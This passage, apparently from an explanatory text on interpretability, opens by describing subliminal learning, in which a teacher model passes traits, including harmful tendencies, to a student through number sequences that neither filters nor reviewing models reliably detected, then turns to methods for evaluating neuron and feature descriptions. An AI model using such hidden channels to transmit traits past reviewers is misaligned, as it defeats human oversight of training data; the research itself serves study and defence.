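Language models can also pass on information that people can't find in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed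 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

As in the relabelling experiment, a model learns something real from data that appear unrelated to it. Reading the examples does not reveal the trait, and the language models that Cloud and colleagues used to look for it did not reliably find it either.

The signal has a different origin, however. A non-robust feature comes from the photographs, and networks of different designs can learn it. Subliminal learning generally worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ be the weights that both models start with, and let the teacher's weights be θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the new trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J d. If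 the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

Δθ = η JᵀJ d,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, take the inner product with d:

d · Δθ = η |J d|² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers that has nothing to do with owls, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves them no further away. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, the difference between their outputs depends on more than d, and the guarantee no longer holds.

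The calculation covers a single small step in which the student sees the teacher's full output. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and uses only the teacher's text, so the experiments are still needed to show that the effect occurs in practice. But the calculation makes it less surprising that nobody could find references to owls in the number sequences. The sequences may contain no pattern that readers in general would connect with owls, only small deviations that shift one particular set of weights in the teacher's direction.

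## Finding and describing what a verbal explanation leaves out

An experimenter can tell that a description of a unit is incomplete without knowing what is missing. If the unit's responses vary in ways the description doesn't predict, the description has left something out.

### Measuring the unexplained variance

To test a description this way, the experimenter has to turn it into numbers. Readers, who can be people or a language model, rate how well each input fits the description. The experimenter uses some of the inputs to fit a line that converts ratings into expected responses, then tests that line on the rest. If f(x) is the unit's response to input x and m(x) is the prediction, the unexplained share of the variance is

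U = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] / Var[f(x)].

A perfect description gives U = 0. A description that does no better than predicting the average response every time gives U = 1.

An artificial unit gives the same response whenever it receives the same input, but a neuron doesn't. If the experimenter shows each stimulus n times and averages the responses, each average still contains noise with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance between repeats of one stimulus. This noise adds to both the prediction errors and the variance of the responses, so the experimenter subtracts it from both:

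U = (M − σ²/n) / (V − σ²/n),

where M is the mean squared error of the predictions and V is the variance of the averaged responses across stimuli. Suppose M = 7, V = 10, σ² = 40 and n = 10. The noise contributes 4 to each, so U = 3/6, or 50%. Without the correction, the description would seem to miss 70%. The corrected figure is unreliable for a neuron that barely responds to anything in the set, because the denominator is then close to zero.

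It is best to calculate U separately for natural, synthetic and perturbed inputs, using the same line each time. Natural inputs show how much the omission matters in ordinary use, but they can't reveal a hidden feature that varies with a described one. Synthetic inputs can separate the two, for example by showing trucks without a visible row of wheels and rows of discs without a truck.

Each perturbed input is a slightly altered copy of an original, and readers rate the two the same. The description therefore predicts the same response to both and can't explain any reliable difference. For a neuron, the experimenter subtracts 2σ²/n from the mean squared difference, because the average response to each input contains noise (σ² is the variance across trials and n is the number of trials per input). Random alterations of the same size are a useful control, because a unit that reacts to any small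 change may not be detecting a particular pattern.

Pooling natural and altered images can hide a description's failure on the altered ones. In the earlier example of a unit that computes a + b, where people can describe only a, the description left 8% of the variance unexplained on natural images and 51% on altered ones. If 95% of the test images are natural and 5% are altered, and the unit's average response is the same for both kinds, the description leaves only 11% of the pooled variance unexplained.

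A feature is *non-verbalizable* if no usable description in ordinary language would let a reader predict the unit's responses. A large U does not by itself prove that the missing feature is non-verbalizable.

### Counterexamples in both directions

A description can fail because some inputs fit it but leave the unit silent, or because some inputs drive the unit but don't fit. Suppose a unit responds to rows of repeated parts, and a researcher who has seen its top-activating examples describes it as a truck detector. Across 10,000 photographs, the invented counts are:

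| | Unit active | Unit silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No truck | 640 | 9,160 | 9,800 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The description's *precision* is the share of trucks that activate the unit (160/200 = 80%). Its *recall* is the share of activating photographs that show a truck (160/800 = 20%). The description correctly predicts whether the unit is active for 93% of the photographs, but mostly because the unit is usually inactive.

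Now suppose the 20 strongest responses all come from trucks with long rows of wheels. A rater who sees only those photographs will find that the description fits every one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this common test measures only recall. Here it measures recall only for the strongest 0.2% of responses, where recall is 100%, so it misses the 640 weaker responses to centipedes, bridges and other things.

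A description can have perfect precision or perfect recall and still be wrong. For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" has perfect recall but is too broad, and "dog" has perfect precision but is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by checking whether the score fell when a correct concept became much too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including correlation and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The truck description has an F1 of 0.32.

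Researchers can estimate both numbers from random samples, without labeling all 10,000 photographs. About 20 of 100 randomly chosen photographs that activate the unit will show trucks, and about 80 of 100 randomly chosen truck photographs will activate it. Researchers also search for rare failures, because random samples often miss them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, searched for inputs that fail to activate a feature, without relying on a verbal description of it. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a sparse autoencoder feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. Among 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

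The new texts seem to have been fair tests. People who didn't know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that didn't activate a feature to be indistinguishable from that feature's examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did. These features therefore separate texts that look alike to people. They may depend on something that readers overlook, or the autoencoder may have divided a concept between features, as in the earlier case of words beginning with "sta".

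In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of counterexample. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between texts with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. Many supposed reasoning features may therefore respond to words that often accompany reasoning, such as "wait" or "but".

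For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and reworded passages of reasoning so that the passages no longer activated them. No feature met Ma and colleagues' criteria for tracking reasoning itself. Those criteria are strict, and the team classified each feature by whichever way of inserting words had the largest effect. The results show that "reasoning" is not an exact description of these features, but they do not show how often that description is wrong on ordinary text.

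Ma and colleagues also suggest why autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose reasoning text activates one shared direction, for "wait", with a strength of 1. A second component of the same overall size is spread over 100 directions and varies with the wording, so each is activated at only about 0.1. In their simplified model, the pressure towards sparsity subtracts a fixed amount from every activation and sets any smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the activation for "wait" falls to 0.7, but less than 0.1% of the variance of the second component remains.

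A search that starts from one corpus or uses one generator will find only some of the counterexamples, so it helps to repeat the search with a different corpus or generator. For an image unit, the experimenter can also start with a photograph that doesn't fit the description and adjust its pixels until the unit responds. If the adjusted photograph still doesn't seem to fit, the unit can respond to something the description omits.

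### Pattern languages and new words

A more exact language may help when ordinary prose is too vague. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a language model ten activating examples of a feature and had it write a pattern instead of a sentence. A pattern can contain exact strings, words in any grammatical form, and categories such as colours. The model can put these in sequence, list them as alternatives, or restrict them to a topic.

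One feature responded to times followed by "p.m.". One person who read a prose description of the feature concluded that it responded to any time in the evening. Everyone who read a pattern specifying a time followed by the exact string "p.m." included "p.m." in their examples.

Patterns were about as accurate as prose, but more consistent. When the researchers drew new samples of a feature's activating examples, the model wrote an identical pattern 33.6% of the time. Two methods that write prose produced identical descriptions 12.2% and 0% of the time. In a study of 24 AI specialists, patterns helped readers tell activating phrases from near misses at least as well as prose for 9 of 12 features. All 12 already had accurate descriptions in both forms, so the study doesn't show that patterns help with features that are hard to describe.

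The patterns can be too terse. A feature that responded to the names of famous musicians got the pattern "musician", which would wrongly lead a reader to expect a strong response to "guitarist". Boggust and colleagues also found that patterns became incoherent for features that mix many concepts. The pattern language shows more clearly how words combine, but its categories are still ordinary words.

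*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes teaching a language model new words. The experimenter represents a new word as a list of numbers and uses it in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer". Each request comes with one answer that shows the intended concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

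Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, using 2,100 training examples for each. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and that in the examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, and a second model condensed its answers into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap, so they left out little for most of these concepts. The model's first one-word synonym closed only 25%.

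A new word that meant "use the word *like* often" closed the whole gap, but the instruction closed only 32% of it. People can describe this concept in a few words, so a poor machine-written description is weak evidence that a concept can't be described.

New words may be more useful for concepts without a convenient name. In one experiment, the concept was "an answer that a stronger model considers more probable than its usual answer". Prompts with a new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples.

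The model's own synonyms can also mislead people. It suggested "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant "one sentence long". Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 43 sentences to 16 and also shortened a different model's answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*. In automated interpretability, a description could therefore score well when a language model reads it but mean something else to a person.

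In these experiments, researchers mostly taught concepts they had chosen in advance. To describe an unnamed unit, they would need examples that vary what the unit encodes without varying much else, so they would face the original problem of choosing stimuli again. People also can't understand a new word until they have seen it used.

### Teaching by example

People can learn some concepts from examples without a definition. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess better than any person. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for a direction v in its activations that separated the continuation it chose from those it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at the same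 depth in a chosen and a rejected continuation, they found

the v with the smallest sum of absolute values such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth.

The researchers reversed the inequality for concepts that AlphaZero avoids. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrate it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero choose the right moves in new positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate directions. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did, which left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

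Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, without seeing names or definitions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
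| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The concepts are hard to put into words. Schut and colleagues describe one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", a description that would not help a player choose a move.

The improvement is encouraging, but the grandmasters may not have learned the specific concepts. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted them to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that top players already look for such moves. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have been a useful comparison. The result also applies only to the small share of concepts that another network could learn, and it took many hours of work by some of the world's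 best players.

### A predictive model as the description

The experimenter can also describe the unit with a model that predicts its responses. A digital twin does this for a neuron, but nobody can read the twin's weights and say what the neuron prefers.

One objection is that a description nobody can read explains nothing. A network's weights predict every response of an artificial unit exactly, so using them as the description makes U zero on any stimulus set. But as Hewitt and colleagues note, access to a network's exact computation does not count as understanding it.

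An unreadable description can still predict responses and guide interventions. Walker and Sinz used their twin to design images that drove real neurons strongly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the chess study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found directions in AlphaZero's activations for chess ideas people already knew. Strengthening one of these directions could help AlphaZero solve more puzzles that required the idea.

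This is a good reply if the goal is to predict or control the unit on familiar kinds of input. It is weaker if the goal is to anticipate failures like those of the V4 models that predicted responses to natural images well but were much less accurate on synthetic ones. Someone who reads "trucks" can think of testing toy trucks, drawings of trucks and trucks seen from the front, but it is hard to come up with such tests from a list of weights.

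A predictive model is therefore most useful alongside a verbal description. The experimenter can train the model to predict the description's errors, f(x) − m(x). If it succeeds on new inputs, the description omits something systematic, and the inputs with the largest predicted errors are the ones to examine. For the supposed truck detector, the model would predict unexpectedly strong responses to centipedes and bridges and unexpectedly weak ones to trucks seen from the front. A person who compared these pictures might notice that the strong responses are to pictures containing rows. If the model fails, the remaining variation may be noise, or there may be too little data to learn the pattern.

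### Which methods could capture a non-robust feature?

A pattern language could not describe a non-robust feature that people can't perceive, because its categories are words for things people already recognize. A new word could refer to such a feature, but it wouldn't help people see it. A model that detects the feature might be able to use the word, much as models responded to "lack" in a way no reader would expect. Hewitt and colleagues suggest training new words on data from subliminal learning but have not yet done so.

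The relabelling experiment showed that a network can learn a non-robust feature from examples, but people probably could not learn one this way. The chess study is not evidence that they could, because the grandmasters could see every piece on the board and only had to learn which arrangements mattered.

A predictive model is the best candidate for capturing what a verbal explanation leaves out, provided that its training set includes altered images. If it is trained only on natural images, it may rely on visible features that vary closely with a faint pattern rather than on the pattern itself. To check, the experimenter can alter new images and test whether the model predicts how the unit's response changes.

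People may be unable to apply even a complete and simple model of this kind by eye. In the earlier example of 10,000 grey pixels that were slightly brighter or darker in pictures of cats, the whole feature is a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs. A person could print the list but would need a computer to tell from it which pictures are of cats.
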